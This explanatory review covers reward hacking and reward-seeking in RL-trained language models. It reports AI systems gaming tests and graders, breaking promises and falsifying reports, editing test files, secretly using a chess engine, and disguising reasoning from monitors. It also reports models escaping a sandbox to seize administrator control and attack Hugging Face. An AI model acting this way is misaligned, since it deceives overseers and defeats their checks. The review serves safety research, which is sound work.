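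Turner concedes that the 2022 argument did not account for pretraining. The argument depended on an agent knowing nothing about reward early in RL, so that other aims would form first. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before RL begins. If the model thinks about reward while doing a task, RL can strengthen that way of thinking.

Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, for this reason and two others. Models may come to behave like the reward-obsessed AI described in their training data, and it has proved easier than expected to train them to prioritise whatever a developer chooses, which could include reward.

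Turner still predicts that standard RL won't spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. The prediction would be wrong if a published result showed an RL-trained system choosing reward over task completion more than 70% of the time in varied tasks. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, without having been instructed to do so or trained on demonstrations of it.

The one-logit example from earlier illustrates why pretraining matters. Suppose a model either does what the user wants or does what it expects the grader to reward, and the logit sets the share *p* of tasks it handles in the second way. Both approaches score on 99% of tasks. On the other 1%, the grader is mistaken and only the second approach scores, so expected reward is 0.99 + 0.01*p*. Raising *p* from 1% to 50% takes about 10,800 units of training time, but raising it from 0.1% to 50% takes about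 101,300. If the grader is mistaken on 10% of tasks, both times are ten times shorter, and if it is never mistaken, the average step is zero.

### The case for expecting reward-seeking

One can expect RL to produce reward-seeking without assuming that it does so by definition. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that reward-seeking is plausible partly because reward is a single goal that applies to every training task. An interest in tidy code helps only with coding, but thinking about what will score well can help with coding, maths and conversation, so training on all three may strengthen it.

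The other reason is that pursuing reward for its own sake requires no extra reasoning. A model might instead have some long-term goal and seek reward only so that training doesn't change that goal. It would then have to keep considering whether seeking reward still served the goal. Seeking reward always would during training, so this reasoning would never affect the model's behaviour and might fade away.

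Redwood Research points out that these arguments support several similar aims. A model might care only about the return on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less. Language models usually get one reward at the end of each answer, and in that case this model behaves exactly like one that seeks reward on the whole answer. Another model might want to be deployed, even if that meant giving up some reward. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that any of these aims will emerge, and allows that training could produce a collection of narrower motives that together score just as well, which is closer to Turner's view.

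Højmark and colleagues add that reward-seeking may be hard to remove. The usual way to correct a wrong aim is to add training tasks where the wrong aim and the right one lead to different behaviour, such as levels with the coin on the left. This works on an agent that has learned to run to the right, because running right no longer earns reward. But a reward-seeker that understands the new tasks would go to the coin and score well there too.

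### Evidence that fits more than one explanation

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compared four pairs of models before and after RL for reasoning. In every pair, the model gamed its tasks more often after RL. The relative increases ranged from 32% to 170%, so a model that gamed 10% of tasks before RL would game between 13% and 27% afterwards. The paper suggests two explanations, neither of which requires the models to value reward. They may have practised similar tricks in training, or learning to reason about legitimate solutions may have made them more prone to gaming.

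OpenAI also found that during the part of o3's RL aimed at capabilities, the model increasingly reasoned about how its environment was graded or overseen. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. In a simpler setting, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* found that the model came to favour hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions.

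A sceptical reply, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, quotes the researchers' caveats about the o3 work. They observed that the rate of successful reward hacking remained very low across the training environments, so reasoning about graders doesn't necessarily lead to cheating. They also wrote that it may be hard to tell whether a model reasons this way because it values reward or because reward serves another goal.

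In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it with RL on coding tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations, including by attempting sabotage.

When the researchers described the cheating as acceptable in the training prompt, the model still learned to cheat but misbehaved much less elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues call this technique, known as inoculation prompting, only a partial remedy because it can still lead to undesirable behaviour.

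The same cheats earned reward under both framings, so the reward alone didn't determine what the model learned. This fits Turner's view that training strengthens whatever thinking led to the rewarded action. It also fits Højmark and colleagues' argument that rewarding disapproved behaviour teaches a model to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly.

### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

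Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking. A model could skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering the grader, and a reward-seeker could behave perfectly if it believed that good behaviour would score best.

Telling the model what its grader prefers is unreliable because capable models suspect a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs about its grader by fine-tuning it, with the usual next-token loss, on invented documents such as memos, news articles and style guides.

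For example, one copy of a model learns from these documents that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while OpenAI's leadership wants ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about the leadership. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants, never how a model responds, so neither copy is shown any behaviour to imitate.

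Describing only one party's preference didn't work. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law preferred comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and started using comprehensions to please them. When the two parties' preferences conflict, the model can't follow the grader and please the other party at the same time.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, a shorter account of the study, defines the result as the grader gap:

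grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the other party prefers them)

If the rates are 90% and 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with the other party has a negative gap.

To compare rates across tasks, the researchers usually convert each one to log-odds, the logarithm of the rate divided by one minus the rate. They do this because, in percentage points, a habit that is already very rare or very common has little room to change. A rise from 45% to 54% is a log-odds gap of 0.36, while a rise from 1% to 10%, also nine points, is a gap of 2.4.

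To check the method, researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the party it had learned to please. The version trained to please the grader had an 81-point gap between the grader and users.

On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's leaning towards the grader. They also acknowledge that differences between the documents could bias the measure towards one party. Because they used the same documents throughout, changes in the gap are more reliable evidence than its size in any one model.

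### The o3 training run

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) of o3, all from one RL run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three choices of coding style, six pairings of four parties, and two directions. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law served as a control because it should have little influence on a coding model.

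The log-odds gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the first checkpoint to the last against every other party. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, though they should also have grown if later checkpoints had simply learned the documents better. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results on the other two were mixed, and the evidence comes from a single training run.

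They then used documents about honesty. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it can't complete its task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants task completion | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
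| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate in the table. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise 91% of the time. A developer who tested only the copy that had learned this might conclude that it was honest, although its honesty depended on its belief about the grader. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

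### From 33 to 86 points

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Both had learned to edit the test files during RL that rewarded passing unit tests. The grader gap for comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over the grader's three opponents, was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

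The documents never mentioned editing test files, and using comprehensions doesn't help a model cheat. The larger gaps therefore suggest that these models had learned something more general than one trick. Redwood Research already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b was more prone to reward hacking than Kimi K2.5, which fits the difference in their results.

But the gap measures how sensitive a model is to the grader, not whether it values reward for its own sake. A model would have a large gap if it wanted the grader's approval above all, if it sought approval to avoid being retrained, or if it had learned to follow grading criteria out of habit without caring about its score. Højmark and colleagues state that their definition doesn't separate valuing approval for its own sake from using it to protect another goal.

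The experiments also didn't offer the model the choice in Turner's definition. Code can work equally well with comprehensions or loops, so a model can follow the grader's style without giving up the task. In the promise test, breaking the promise completed the task and, in one condition, also satisfied the grader. Neither test let the model change its recorded reward. The 86-point gap is therefore compatible with Turner's prediction, and with the concession that RL can strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has from pretraining.

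One o3 transcript comes closer to Turner's choice. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. A late checkpoint reasoned about the grader and answered 4, giving up the task for the expected reward. However, the researchers describe the transcript as cherry-picked, and the model did not try to alter the reward signal.

*Fitness-Seekers* proposes a more direct test. Developers would give a model real control over its own training in an isolated environment, tell it truthfully that they had done so, and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its current reward should do this even if it expects developers to reject it afterwards, while one that wants to be deployed should not. However, the model may not believe that it has this control.

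Models' internal representations provide another kind of evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Anthropic described the changes as mostly superficial, such as fewer of the stylistic habits that graders encourage. The suppression experiment shows that representing a grader can affect what a model does, but not why the model responds to graders.

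A reward isn't necessary for this sensitivity. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to make the grader-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b, which had the 81-point gap. They collected examples of the model acting on the grader's preferences, rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing the grader appeared to be the model's own aim, and trained it to reproduce the edited examples by minimising a loss. RL can produce the same kind of behaviour without anyone writing such examples.

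## Whether a better objective closes the gap

Training can strengthen a hack only if the grader scores it well, regardless of the model's goal, so the obvious remedy is to change what the grader scores. Researchers disagree about whether such changes can solve the problem or whether each one leaves a smaller gap that stronger optimisation will expose.

### The case for repair

NIST treats reward hacking as a problem of task design. Developers who use RL have to build training tasks carefully so that models don't learn unintended solutions that earn a high reward. On this view, a hack is a bug that engineers can trace and fix.

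Rogero describes how several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced the habit to a single source, a reward model that was meant to give the AI a "Nerdy" personality but scored answers higher if they mentioned such creatures. The company had also fine-tuned newer models on outputs from the models trained with that reward, so supervised training passed on a habit that the reward had created.

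A more general argument for the engineering view is that an objective doesn't have to be accurate as long as it ranks good behaviour first. In the earlier coding example, the grader gave hard-wired code 1.0 and a real fix 0.9, although their true values were −1 and 1. Suppose engineers lower the score for hard-wired code to 0.5. The grader still overrates it by 1.5 points, but stronger optimisation now helps. With β at 0.1, the best policy writes real fixes 99.8% of the time, and reducing β raises that share further. The proxy is still hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, because replacing failures with hard-wired code would raise the score and lower the true value, but optimisation no longer converges on hard-wired code.

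Wang and colleagues think the problem lies deeper than individual bugs. Their proxy compression hypothesis is that every grader reduces many features of an answer, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, to one number, so very different answers can get the same score. The hypothesis also covers automatic checkers, which people often assume are robust because they are objective. A checker that looks only at the final answer to a maths problem gives the same mark to a sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

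Equal marks push a model towards the worse answer only when that answer is easier to produce, which Wang and colleagues expect to be common. The engineers were able to fix the coding grader because they already knew about hard-wired code. But under strong optimisation, a grader would have to rank some good answer above every bad one the model might find, including those nobody has thought of.

### Hidden tests

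A standard way to improve the objective for coding tasks is to grade the model on tests it can't see. Code that hard-codes the expected outputs for the visible tests will usually fail on new inputs, so it loses its advantage over a real fix.

Suppose hidden tests catch nine tenths of the hard-wired code that the model in the example writes at the start, and score it zero. The other tenth happens to pass and still scores 1.0. The table shows how much hard-wired code the best policy then produces.

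| β | Hard-wired code, visible tests only | Hard-wired code, with hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 2% |
| 0.03 | 65% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 99% |

The hidden tests are very effective at moderate strength, raising the true value from −0.30 to 0.69 at a β of 0.03. But training selects for the hacks the tests miss, and with enough optimisation those hacks come to dominate too.

The tests also have to stay hidden. According to Rogero, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, the team's agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

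The most serious case came from OpenAI's training. For more than two months in 2026, its models exploited an internal software management system, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company revoked the access, patched the holes and continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's automatic scorer.

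Rogero finds general agreement that making tests and environments harder to exploit reduces reward hacking. But no known remedy is robust to rapid gains in capability, and more capable models have more ways to cheat on hard tasks. Rogero also expects that checking code, rather than writing it, may increasingly become the bottleneck in software development.

### Staying close to a base policy

Another approach keeps the proxy but limits how far the policy can move from behaviour for which the proxy is known to work. The usual KL penalty does this imperfectly. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) proposes a different penalty with a guarantee.

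The guarantee builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, in which a reasonable proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Call the correlation r, and measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under that policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. When the policy changes, the average error can rise by at most √χ², where χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new behaviour is from the old. Assuming the worst about the error gives

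gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Developers can't compute the true reward, so they can't maximise the left-hand side. If they have an estimate of r, they can maximise the right-hand side instead, and any policy that makes it positive is better than the base policy.

χ² is calculated by dividing the square of each behaviour's new probability by its old probability, adding up the results and subtracting one from the total. In the coding example, it is 1/0.30 − 1 = 2.3 for always writing real fixes and 1/0.02 − 1 = 49 for always writing hard-wired code. The KL divergences are 1.2 and 3.9 nats. The hard-wired policy is therefore about three times as far from the starting policy as the real-fix policy by KL divergence, but 21 times as far by χ². The policy with the highest guaranteed gain writes real fixes 93% of the time and hard-wired code 7%, for a true value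 of 0.85, compared with a best of 0.78 under any KL penalty.

Laidlaw also recommends applying the penalty to *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, instead of to the choice of action alone. For example, suppose a robot starts a 100-step task by choosing between two doors, and its base policy takes the left door 1% of the time. A new policy always goes left and then acts exactly as the base policy would. Only one choice in 100 has changed, but the robot now spends almost the whole task in places the base policy rarely visited, where nobody has checked the proxy. A penalty on occupancy measures accounts for all that time.

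Laidlaw reports that this method worked better than KL penalties in five environments, one of which involved training a language model on human feedback. When a language model gives a single answer and gets a single score, its occupancy measure is its distribution over answers, so any improvement in that case must come from using χ² instead of KL.

The right strength for the penalty depends on r, which is 0.81 in the coding example, and nobody can calculate r without knowing the true reward. If the developers believed it was 0.999, the same formula would give them a policy that hard-wires 27% of its code, with a true value of 0.46. In practice they would have to choose the strength by judgement or testing. The penalty also depends only on how rare a behaviour was, not on how good it is. An excellent fix that the base policy would write once in 1,000 attempts has a χ² of 999, so the penalty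 discourages it more than it discourages hard-wired code.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, the robot treats the written reward as evidence of the designer's goal. It infers what goal would have led a sensible designer to write that reward, given the situations the designer had in mind.

In the main example of "Inverse Reward Design", a designer writes a reward for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt to reach a target. The designer never thinks of lava, so the reward gives lava a value of zero. On a new map that contains lava, a robot that follows the reward literally will walk across it if that saves a few steps.

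Inverse reward design applies Bayes' rule:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) · P(true reward)

The first factor on the right models designers as more likely to write a reward if optimising it gives good results, by their true reward, in the environment they designed it for. Lava never appeared there, so the designer would have written the same formula whether lava was worth 10, 0 or −10. The written zero is therefore no evidence of lava's true value. If the robot then chooses the route with the best worst case, it will give up 4 points on a detour to avoid a possible loss of 10. In simulations, robots that planned this way entered the lava much less often than robots that treated the written reward as the true one.

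The same cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar paved road. It also needs to recognise lava as something new, which it can't do if its sensors represent lava and dirt in the same way. The method further assumes that the designer's reward works well in the environment it was chosen for, and this assumption fails in the best-known case of specification gaming. OpenAI's boat agent circled the lagoon in the same game for which the researchers had chosen the reward, so a robot that made this assumption would have had no reason to doubt the score.

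He and Dragan's *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) addresses part of this problem by assuming the designer will revise the reward. While the designer is still working, the method searches for environments where the current reward might produce bad behaviour and shows them to the designer. In a simplified driving task, the car's behaviour in unseen environments improved faster with this method. It automates the bug search that the engineering view relies on, but it still needs a person who can recognise bad behaviour when they see it.

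### Penalising the visible part of a hack

Developers can also penalise hacking itself, but this requires a detector, which is another proxy. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and when a model is about to take a shortcut, this text often mentions it. A program that scans the text can catch many hacks, so developers may be tempted to include its output in the reward.

Rogero cites OpenAI research showing that when developers add monitors of written reasoning to the training signal, models can learn to disguise their reasoning while they continue reward hacking.

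Under any objective, training favours the behaviour that scores highest. If a shortcut scores 1.0, honest work scores 0.9 and mentioning a shortcut lowers the score by 0.5, then a mentioned shortcut scores 0.5 and an unmentioned one still scores 1.0, so the highest-scoring behaviour is to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Applying the same penalty to every shortcut would make honest work score highest, but that requires detecting the unmentioned ones. The same is true if the penalty is a term added to a loss instead of a deduction from a reward.

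Someone who counted only openly discussed shortcuts would then conclude that the model was improving. Such a penalty can also make later hacks harder to catch, because it trains the model to leave out the evidence that monitors use.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

Despite these limits, some leading models now rarely cheat on tests designed to catch cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of its runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan writes the scenarios itself and keeps them private so they don't end up in training data. It had tested 20 models by early December.

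| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Faisal adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

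Small differences in the table may not mean much, since Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average can hide frequent cheating in one scenario, because a model that always cheated there and never in the other 24 would score 4%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. Developers can evidently produce capable models that rarely cheat on tasks of this kind, which supports the engineering view. Because Gray Swan tests finished models, its results don't show whether the low rates came from better rewards, supervised examples or something else.

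### A chess engine and the words "your ability"

A model that rarely cheats on one test can appear to cheat every time on another. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a chess experiment with an earlier Astra model than the one in Gray Swan's table. The prompt described a test of "your ability to play chess" against the best chess programs, in which only a win would score. In all 20 games, Astra used the chess engine Stockfish to choose its moves. It won 19, drew one and never disclosed the engine in its final output.

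Hoang then linked the phrase "your own ability" to a short file that defined it as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file didn't mention engines or forbid any tool. Astra played five games, read the file at the start of each, never used the engine and lost all five.

Five games are too few to establish a rate, since a model that used the engine 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of avoiding it in all five. Hoang then tried 41 wordings three times each and ran ten new games with each of the five most promising. The wording clearly had a large effect. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten, and three short definitions based on the word "reasoning" reduced it to zero in ten, while "Your own knowledge" left it at three.

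Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability, and that failing to infer an unstated rule differs from knowingly breaking one. Under Krakovna and colleagues' definition, the first 20 games were still specification gaming, because Astra met the objective as written but missed the intended outcome. That definition doesn't require the model to have understood what the designer wanted. Astra gamed the instruction even though it was ambiguous, so Hoang's result bears more on the model's motives than on whether the test failed.

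If a model misread the task, clearer wording should fix the problem. Brendan Long, replying to Hoang, objected that this works only in hindsight. Hoang could try dozens of phrasings and see which one worked, but someone using an AI for a practical purpose needs to know beforehand that it will do what they intend.

Explicit rules don't always work either. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 leading models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts. With no rule against cheating, the models cheated 33.0% of the time. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under anti-cheating prompts. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure.

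Misunderstanding is a poor explanation in those cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about forbidden actions and then carrying them out, and Claude Mythos Preview recognising the rules but making exceptions for itself. Together with Hoang's games, this suggests that clear instructions remove much of the measured cheating, and that what remains depends on the model.

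### Better aims or better-fitted tests

A low rate of cheating on the test could mean that a model has come to care about doing tasks properly. It could also mean that its training covered the kinds of cheating tested, or that it behaves well because it expects a grader to notice cheating. Keeping the scenarios private prevents a developer from training on those exact scenarios, but not on similar ones.

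Several findings suggest that low cheating rates depend heavily on circumstances. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* studied GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro in games of chess and noughts and crosses. The models cheated less when they had a workable honest alternative, so even a model willing to cheat will have a low rate on a test where honest work usually succeeds. Rogero notes a similar result from Thaman's benchmark, where models that took no shortcuts on the standard tasks sometimes took them on harder versions.

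Whether an agent cheats also depends on what it sees its teammates do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The agents then worked on a new problem where they could see no teammates' work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The cheating rate of agents working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how the same agents behave in a team.

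Measured rates also depend on how hard the testers look. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to search records of agents' reasoning and actions for rule-breaking, and treats its counts as lower bounds because the search may miss some cases. NIST likewise presents its figures as what its current tool detected, not as absolute claims about any model. On the cybersecurity benchmark that Kouremetis used, NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another audit had found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of passes when the prompt didn't forbid it. The audits covered different models and counted different things, but rates that vary a hundredfold are still a reason to be cautious about any single one.

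Planting loopholes in tasks can make detection more reliable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds known hacks to a standard set of command-line tasks, so that a program can detect with certainty when an agent uses one. It also varies how much the prompt reveals about the hack, to test whether a general instruction prevents exploits that it doesn't describe. A model that avoided loopholes covered by neither its training nor its instructions would provide better evidence of good aims than one that rarely exploited familiar loopholes.
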